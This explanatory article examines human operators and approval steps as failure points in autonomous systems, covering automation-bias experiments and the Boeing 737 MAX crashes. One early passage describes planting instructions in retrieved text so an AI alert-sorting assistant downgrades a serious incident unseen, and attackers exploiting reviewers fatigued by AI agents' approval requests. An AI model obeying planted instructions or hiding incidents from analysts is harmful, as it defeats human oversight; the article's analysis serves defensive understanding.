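# Operator consoles and human approval steps as points of failure and attack in autonomous systems

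## The operator's place in an autonomous system, and three ways it fails

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with little step-by-step direction from a person. Airliners on autopilot, satellites, driverless taxis, power-grid controls and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are all autonomous to some degree, and nearly all of them still have a human operator. The operator usually works at a console, a set of screens and controls for monitoring the system and sending it commands. Engineers and regulators tend to count the operator as a safeguard, but the system can also fail at this point in three ways. The operator can make a mistake, an attacker can take over the console, or an attacker can deceive the operator.

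How much an autonomous system depends on its operator varies with whether it waits for a decision before acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits, and AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes a person approving each decision first. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only in the second arrangement. The military-ethics guide *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a pilot in the loop, who uses an AI system to identify a target and then authorises every stage of the engagement. A pilot on the loop would only supervise, and override the system if necessary. An approval step is a point at which a proposed action goes ahead only if a person accepts it. A system can have approval steps for a few dangerous actions and run unattended for the rest.

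### One decision, from sensor to valve

In a chemical plant, for example, a gauge measures the pressure in a tank. Software turns the raw signal into a reading, compares it with the permitted range and calculates that the pressure will pass the limit in ten minutes. The console displays the reading, an alarm and a recommendation to open a relief valve. The operator weighs this against whatever else she knows and decides to open the valve. She clicks a button, which sends a command to a motor at the valve, and the motor executes it. A moment later the gauge sends back a new reading, and she can see whether the pressure is falling. Satellite engineers call such returning measurements telemetry.

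A mistaken operator is a person who takes the wrong action with a working console and no attacker. The mistake occurs in her judgement if she misunderstands what the tank is doing, or in the command if she understands but clicks the wrong valve. A broken gauge or a software bug earlier in the path may have led to the mistake, since she can only judge from the information that reaches her.

A console is compromised when an attacker can influence its display or its commands. The attacker might hold the displayed pressure steady while the real pressure climbs, change the operator's "open" command to "close", or send commands when the operator has entered none. Skill is a weak defence, because an excellent operator who reasons correctly from false readings will do the wrong thing, and one who knows the system's true state may find that her controls no longer carry out her commands.

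A deceived approver is someone an attacker tricks into approving an action they would have refused had they understood it. This can happen even when the console works as designed. For example, an attacker might phone the control room, claim to be the valve contractor and ask the operator to approve an override before the shift ends. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means using deception or pressure to get someone to do something harmful.

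Breaking in and deceiving have become harder to tell apart now that software reads and summarises information for operators. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) separates the compromise of computing resources from influence through interfaces that a system exposes on purpose. Its running example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves, the assistant downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears of it. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server, so a defence that looks only for break-ins has nothing to detect. An attacker can also combine the two methods, for example by breaking into a console to show its approver a harmless-looking request.

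Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, treats human comprehension itself as a target. An attacker who controls what supervisors see, when they see it and how it is framed may not need to defeat any technical control. Dykstra suggests that attackers could time an action to coincide with a flood of alerts, or exploit the fatigue of a reviewer whose AI agents keep asking for approval of small changes. The paper is a taxonomy with hypothetical examples, so it does not establish how often such attacks happen.

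### What designers automate and what they leave

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work along that path into four functions that a designer can automate separately and to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the tank example, the machine does all of the gathering, nearly all of the analysis, most of the choosing (it recommends one valve) and all of the acting. The operator only approves the recommendation. A company could truthfully claim that a human makes the final decision and still mislead people about how much the human decides.

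The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, draws the same conclusion for software that makes decisions about people. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also observed that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The classic account of how it changes that work for the worse is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper starts from the designer's view that operators are unreliable and that a good system should do without them. The designer automates whatever he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too rare or too awkward to program, plus the duty of watching the machine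 and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that the work left to the operator demands more skill than the original job did and offers less chance to acquire it. Hand skills decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall well only what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing right now, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. An operator who must take over suddenly has had no time to build it, and she takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs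 unusual handling.

Watching is no easier than intervening. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. So the plant needs an alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that is used because it decides better and faster than a person can. The operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

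She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should do so automatically. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, which is one reason aviation has had to take the problem so seriously. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

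Bainbridge reasoned from process plants and a modest number of studies, and she gave no measurement of how much skill an operator loses or how fast, but her argument has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed three technology-dependent fields to see where her ironies persisted almost thirty years later.

### Slips and intended errors

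Operators with working consoles make two kinds of error, which need different protection. In a slip, the operator does something she did not intend, such as clicking valve 21 when she means to open valve 12. In an intended error, she takes the action she meant to take, but it is the wrong one, such as opening valve 12 because she has misdiagnosed the fault.

A prompt that asks "Open valve 21?" has a fair chance of catching the slip if she reads it. It does almost nothing to stop the intended error, because she will read the prompt, agree and click yes. Quick feedback works in much the same way. Bainbridge noted that people controlling equipment by hand often see the results of their actions within seconds and correct themselves, but get no such signal when they make the same sorts of error setting up automatic equipment. For example, a wrong number in a program that will run tomorrow looks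 the same on the screen as a right one.

Catching an intended error requires an independent check, meaning a source of information or a barrier to action that does not depend on the console or person being checked. Examples are a mechanical dial on the tank wall and an interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. An interlock might keep the valve closed above a certain temperature, whoever gives the command to open it. Bainbridge advised placing such checks on the effects of actions, except where the steps must follow a fixed order, because checking effects requires no assumptions about the operator's strategy. Such an interlock stops both slips and intended errors, and it may also stop an attacker's command if the attacker cannot reach the interlock. But it will also block the right action in some emergency its designer did not foresee.

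The other common answer is to add a second person. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, forbids users of certain high-risk identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement that they verify it separately matters most, because two people who read the same false display will probably agree, and their agreement is very little evidence that the match is correct.

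### Automation bias

Automation bias, a common kind of intended error around automated aids, is the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard wording, "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces omission errors, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. For example, an operator might do nothing as the dial on a tank rises into the red because the alarm is silent. It also produces commission errors, where a person acts on the aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, such as venting a tank on a false alarm when its dial reads normal. Psychologists have measured both kinds of error in pilots.

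Relying on an aid that is nearly always right is sensible, because an operator who double-checked everything would work no faster than one without the aid. Sterz and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which people trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs. General advice to be more suspicious could therefore do as much harm as good. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

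Automation bias exposes operators to attacks as well as honest mistakes. After years of correct readings, an operator trusts the aid, and an attacker who controls it can exploit that trust. Suppressing an alarm invites an omission error and faking one invites a commission error, so the attacker can get the operator to cause the damage.

### When an approval step is a safeguard

An approval step protects a system only if the operator has accurate information, enough time, the competence to judge and the power to refuse. If any of these is missing, the operator can still click to approve, and the system still records consent.

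Sterz and colleagues derive a similar list from the idea that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. The overseer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation and the available remedies (epistemic access), be able to decide and follow through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Epistemic access requires time and competence. The paper's warning about "pseudo-options" applies to approval steps, because a stop button that does not work, or a refusal that the organisation ignores by default, gives a person only the appearance of control. Attention belongs on the list too. If overseeing a fleet of vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, the arrangement has failed, regardless of the person's character.

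The EDPS collected cases in which one condition or another was missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but management set targets for volume. These cases show that an employer can disable an approval step without changing the software. However, they involve paperwork systems, which are very different from a cockpit, and the EDPS relies on other people's investigations.

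Removing the choice may also change how people perceive their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight built around a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This finding doesn't show whether they would also watch less carefully.

Some of the conditions can be tested. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes a maximum workload per shift, authority for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and false anomalies that supervisors inject to see whether operators notice. It also states that an organisation should not put a system that needs frequent human intervention into service until it has fixed the system. Forty years earlier, Bainbridge had expressed a reservation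 about using false anomalies, warning that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

A deceived approver may have ample time, long experience and full authority to refuse, and still make the wrong decision because she lacks accurate information. Better training and stricter sign-off rules therefore do less against deception than against ordinary error.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from aviation and spaceflight

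Most industries don't publish their operator errors. Bainbridge complained that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because the figures were hard to interpret. Aviation is the main exception. Government investigators examine accidents, use recorders and wreckage to reconstruct what the crew saw and did, and publish their findings with recommendations. Space agencies have often done the same for lost spacecraft, where telemetry may be the only evidence.

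The findings can then inform design standards. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, lists numbered requirements for what an automated system should provide to its users and cites the underlying research. Engineers can use these requirements to check a design, and critics can look up the research to see whether it supports them. Few other fields in which people supervise machines have a comparable process for turning accident findings into design rules.

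Aviation accident reports alone cannot show how reliable operators are, because investigators study the flights that went wrong and seldom the thousands on which a pilot corrected the automation. Flight crews also train and retrain far more than clerks who approve payments. Accident investigators deal overwhelmingly with honest error, so much of the evidence on attackers who seize a console or trick an approver has to come from power companies, financial firms and software security, where victims decide how much to disclose.

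## Pilots who trusted a false engine-fire warning

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment with airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested about two dozen pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They put the pilots in a flight simulator and planted faults in its automation. Some of the faults went unannounced, to test for omission errors. Another was a false report of an engine fire, to test for a commission error.

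Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the flights, which went from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that they had five indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the crew-alerting screen. When the screen showed a false fire warning in flight, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

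In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a message on that screen was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs of one, it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it, so a lecture on diagnosing engine fires would have taught them nothing new.

Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were likely to recall expected cues that had never appeared. For example, a pilot who expects a burning engine to run hot might sincerely remember a high temperature reading that was never displayed. For accident investigators, a crew's honest account of having cross-checked a warning is therefore weak evidence that they did, and a recording of what the instruments showed is much better.

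The unannounced faults included a new altitude that the system loaded wrongly and a turn that it failed to carry out properly. Pilots could catch these only by comparing the displays with air traffic control's instructions, and they missed roughly half of them.

The sample was small, and a simulator may exaggerate the response to a fire warning. Pilots use simulators to practise emergencies, so they have reason to expect one, and shutting down a healthy engine there endangers nobody. The experiment also had no group flying without the automation, so it couldn't show whether the automation made the pilots less watchful or whether they would have missed the same faults anyway.

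### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using 80 students instead of pilots. Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each student used a computer screen with four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which took the most constant attention. Another part had four gauges, and the student had to press a button within ten seconds when a gauge entered its red zone. A map showed the aircraft passing coloured waypoints, and the student also had to press a button at each one.

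Half the students had an automated aid in the fourth part of the screen that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right. The other half had no aid. Everyone faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of these events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

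Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. Aviation Today also cites a simulation by other researchers in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

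Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table gives each group's average number of correct responses. The figures for silence and wrong instructions were calculated from the error rates and totals in Skitka's final report.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
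| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on events where it was right and about 6 fewer on events where it was wrong. If every error is equally bad, the students were better off with it. But if an error on an event where the aid was wrong is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary miss, the aid does net harm. Shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than reporting a waypoint late, so an average score can make an aid look safer than it is.

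The students who had both the aid and perfectly accurate gauges scored 88.7. A student who followed every instruction from the aid without looking at a gauge would have scored 88, so the students did barely better with the aid than the aid would have done alone.

### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Holding pilots accountable for their decisions, the obvious remedy, made no significant difference to their performance when Mosier and colleagues imposed it in the experiment. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. That result came from an analysis after the fact, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

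*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students, unlike the pilots, made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The difference may be that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a licensing authority, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, accountability would help most among people who have previously been least accountable.

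The same research group used the gauge-and-map task again to test training, on-screen reminders and a second crew member in one experiment. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

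Only the training about the errors helped. Students who had it still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, or more than 40%, compared with 3.8 for students told only that they could check. Students told that they must check followed an average of 3.3, which was not a statistically reliable improvement, and the word "Verify" had no detectable effect. These results are discouraging for designers who hope to fix an approval step by adding text to the screen.

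None of these measures reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in their journal article on the crews. This is probably because a person can question a wrong instruction, but has no cue to check the gauges when the system gives no alert. To catch a problem the system missed, the student would have had to keep scanning the gauges while nothing seemed to be happening.

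Having a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error. On average, the students missed 31% of the events for which the aid gave no alert. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 of the six events, but they missed nearly two.

The multiplication is valid only if one person's miss doesn't make the other's more or less likely. Here both members of the pair had the same aid, and its silence gave both the same reason to stop looking. Each could also rely on the other. Skitka's final report cites earlier work by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as a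 member of a group.

The experiment put the pairs at some disadvantage, because the co-pilots also had to work through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. Real co-pilots have other duties too, but unlike the students, they are trained to monitor and challenge a colleague. A parallel simulator study with two-pilot crews still found automation bias, though it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

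A second person can provide an independent check only if the designer gives them different evidence, or at least has them look at the evidence before they see the aid's output. For example, one pilot could read out the engine temperature before hearing that the computer has reported a fire.

### Whether people ignore the evidence or never look

A person might make a commission error because they see the contradicting gauge but trust the computer more, or because they never look at the gauge. To test this, Skitka gave seventy students both sources at once. The students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the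 stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

The bias mostly disappeared. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students generally went with whichever source was more reliable. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but these cancelled out. Skitka's final report concludes that people in the earlier experiments had failed to check the other sources before acting, rather than checking them and discounting what they found.

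Checking is hard because it means looking away from something else, and a paper exercise removes that difficulty, along with the alarm and the hurry. The result is good evidence that people can sensibly weigh a computer against a gauge when shown both, but much weaker evidence about how pilots think during a fire warning.

In the gauge-and-map experiments, the aid always prompted the student to act, while the correct response to its false alarms was usually to do nothing. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting. The engine-fire case is ambiguous in the same way, because shutting down an engine feels like dealing with the problem.

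Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed these findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and explained both problems largely in terms of attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. It appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one, so the person misses the machine's failures. In automation bias, they argue, attention is similarly withdrawn from the other evidence, and a person can even look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

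This account fits the pilots well, since they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, training did cut the students' commission errors by about a third, so it can reduce the bias even if it cannot prevent it.

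### When relying on the aid is rational

There is a serious objection to calling any of this a bias, since it is sensible to rely on an aid that is nearly always right. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored badly. Even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare fault occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required.

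As a rough standard, checking the aid is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on its error, and *c* is the loss from checking, assuming a check always exposes the error. If the aid is wrong once in a thousand times, checking every time is wasteful when the loss from an error equals that of ten checks, but skipping checks is reckless when it equals that of a million.

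In the 1999 experiment, about 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong, and the students could have caught every error by checking the gauges. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the effort it took was less than about 6% of the harm an error would do. The students estimated that about 18% of the instructions were wrong, which gave them roughly three times as much reason to check.

Students with the aid also don't seem to have used the attention they saved for anything else. They tracked the target no better than students without it and found the task no easier. This is evidence against the view that they were sensibly saving effort, but it doesn't rule that out, because nobody measured how much attention a glance at the gauges took.

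The pilots' behaviour is harder to defend as rational. Most fire warnings are genuine, but the pilots could have checked the other indicators before acting on this one. Checking would have taken a little time, which matters if the engine really is burning, but the pilots themselves said on the questionnaire that they should not shut down an engine on the message alone.

Experiments would give better evidence if they separately varied the aid's reliability, the seriousness of an error and the effort of checking, while recording what people look at. People who rely on an aid sensibly will check more when it becomes less reliable or errors become more serious, while those whose trust is misplaced will carry on as before, even when checking takes almost no effort. The error rate alone cannot distinguish the two groups, since both will be misled by some rare failures.

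Skitka's final report offers slight evidence that students adjusted sensibly to the aid's errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although the report's text describes the relationship the other way round. Distrust may have led students to check the gauges more, but checking the gauges may instead have led them to notice more errors and distrust the aid.

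### People checking advice from AI

The aids in the early experiments announced simple events, which people could check against a gauge. Advice from newer AI systems is often harder to check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how far 9,000 adults in nine countries deferred to such advice. Participants had to identify aircraft and could get advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

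This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make some people rely on it more than they should. But the experiment didn't teach anyone about AI. It compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show that an introduction would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public who had no aircraft at risk.

Expertise in the task partly protects people from wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers classified about 20% correctly and the very experienced ones about 46%. Unlike the pilots, these readers almost certainly looked at the evidence,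 because the image was in front of them. But classifying a mammogram takes more judgement than reading a gauge, so a confident suggestion can sway it more easily.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who were given error-free recommendations.

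Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial doesn't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 12-point gap may come partly from bad advice misleading doctors and partly from the other group having three more correct answers to draw on. The 1999 experiment could separate these effects because half its students had no aid.

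Beck and colleagues tested the design of the checking task on a much larger sample in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Their 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, and the researchers randomly varied whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it. Requiring corrections made people engage less and accept more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who were favourable to it, although the researchers did not assign these attitudes.

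The finding about corrections matters for approval steps, where refusing is often more work than accepting. If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write an explanation to refuse, every error she finds makes more work for her. Even if she is well trained and suspicious of the system, she may find fewer errors by the end of a long shift.

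## The Boeing 737 MAX and its reliance on pilots to correct the automation

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered this kind of malfunction during the design but rated it as only moderately serious because it expected pilots to notice and correct it at once. The MAX crews had to work out which of several simultaneous warnings mattered while pulling hard to keep the nose up, which was harder than doubting a single message, as pilots had to do in the engine-fire experiment.

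### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and these tend to push the nose up further when the aircraft is already at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

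Pilots raise and lower the nose by pulling and pushing a control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail. They can also trim the aircraft by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose stays at the same angle without a constant pull or push. If the stabiliser is far out of position, the column can become too heavy to hold.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and issued recommendations in September 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (the wing extensions for take-off and landing) fully retracted. It compared the reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors with a threshold that varied with speed. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved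 the stabiliser to lower the nose, then moved it back once the reading had dropped. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they used them, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

When the sensor works, this process ends by itself because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. A reading that is 20° too high can stay above the threshold even as the aircraft dives. At one point on Lion Air 610, the left sensor showed 18° nose-up while the right one showed 3° nose-down. MCAS used only the left reading, so the disagreement did not stop it.

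Pilots can counter the automation with two cut-out switches in the cockpit that disconnect the electric trim motor. They then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three crews with the same fault

The Lion Air aircraft first flew with the fault on the evening before the crash. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, an engineer in Denpasar had just replaced the left sensor, and the replacement read about 21° too high. On flight 043 to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake almost as soon as the aircraft left the ground. This "stick shaker" warns pilots that the wing is close to stalling.

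The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before departure. He compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat then noticed the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, and the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the motor. He later turned it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta and landed, with the stick shaker active for about 96 minutes.

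The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. The captain's stick shaker activated at lift-off, and the displays warned that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The captain asked the first officer for the memorised first steps of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not carry them out. When the flaps retracted, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, then retracted them without recorded discussion. Over the next six minutes, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times, and the captain countered nearly every movement with his trim switches.

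Meanwhile the first officer looked for the airspeed checklist, told the captain that there wasn't one, and then found it. One step required the crew to compare their airspeeds with a table once the aircraft was in trim and stable, but MCAS kept pushing it out of trim. The two pilots' airspeed readings differed by about 15 knots, less than the 20-knot difference that the checklist treated as a sign of unreliable airspeed. Air traffic controllers, who had heard only of a "flight control problem", gave the crew eight heading changes.

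The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the last minute of the recording, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. By the end, the first officer was pulling with up to 103 pounds (46 kg) of force. When he exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to the controllers, replied that it was OK.

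On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines 302 jumped to 74.5°, 59° above the right sensor's. The crew got the same warnings as the Lion Air crews, plus a general caution alert. After two MCAS movements, they discussed the cut-out switches and then apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. According to the KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the crew found that manual trimming was not working. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was probably back on.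 Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS lowered the nose again and the aircraft dived.

This crew knew the remedy but used it too late. A procedure that works early in a malfunction may fail once the stabiliser has moved too far, so safety depends on how quickly the pilots recognise the malfunction.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers classify each possible malfunction by the severity of its consequences, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how strictly they must protect against it. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload, and the FAA accepted the classification. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots test the change in a simulator and kept the same class.

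Boeing reasoned that the pilots would see the trim wheel turning, feel the column grow heavier or notice the nose dropping, and could then level the aircraft with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency with an existing procedure that includes the cut-out switches. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. It could also argue that the pilots did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving, since the remedy was the same whatever the cause.

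The simulator tests followed this logic. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings, which made the problem much easier for them to diagnose than for the airline crews.

The table compares four of Boeing's assumptions with the recorded flights. The reaction times are sums of intervals in the NTSB and KNKT accounts.

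| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the malfunction | Flight 043's captain recognised it after three movements; flight 610's crew never identified it |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | The first nose-up trim came about 11 seconds after the movement began on flight 610, and about 12 seconds on flight 302 |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | Flight 610's first officer was pulling with up to 103 pounds of force and the aircraft kept descending |
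| Trained crews follow the memorised procedure | Flight 043's crew did; flight 610's did not; flight 302's used the switches but apparently turned the motor back on |

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators also found Boeing had wrongly assumed crews could respond correctly to the malfunction within three seconds. The pilots may have pulled on the column before they trimmed, so their first reaction took at most 11 or 12 seconds. But pulling does not move the stabiliser back, and the crew of flight 043 took much longer to isolate the motor. They used the cut-out switches more than two minutes after the captain had reported an instrument failure by radio.

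Boeing had also reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again later. Even the captain who landed safely misidentified the source, reporting afterwards that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, had been running in the wrong direction.

The "major" rating depended on pilots almost always containing the malfunction. By the usual convention, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If the malfunction occurred as often as a major failure may, crews could fail to contain it at most once in 10,000 times without crashes exceeding the catastrophic limit. The malfunction occurred on three flights, and two of them crashed. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often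 crews would fail, but two crashes would be very unlikely if the rate were that low.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It also faulted the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly but gave no clear direction on how to test that assumption with multiple alerts. In 2002, the FAA and industry had warned in a joint study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

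### The missing alert

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which tells pilots that the two angle-of-attack readings differ, could have pointed to the faulty sensor. The approved design of the MAX included this alert, but a software error made it appear only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found it, the company decided that the missing alert was not a flight-safety problem and scheduled the correction for the next display update.

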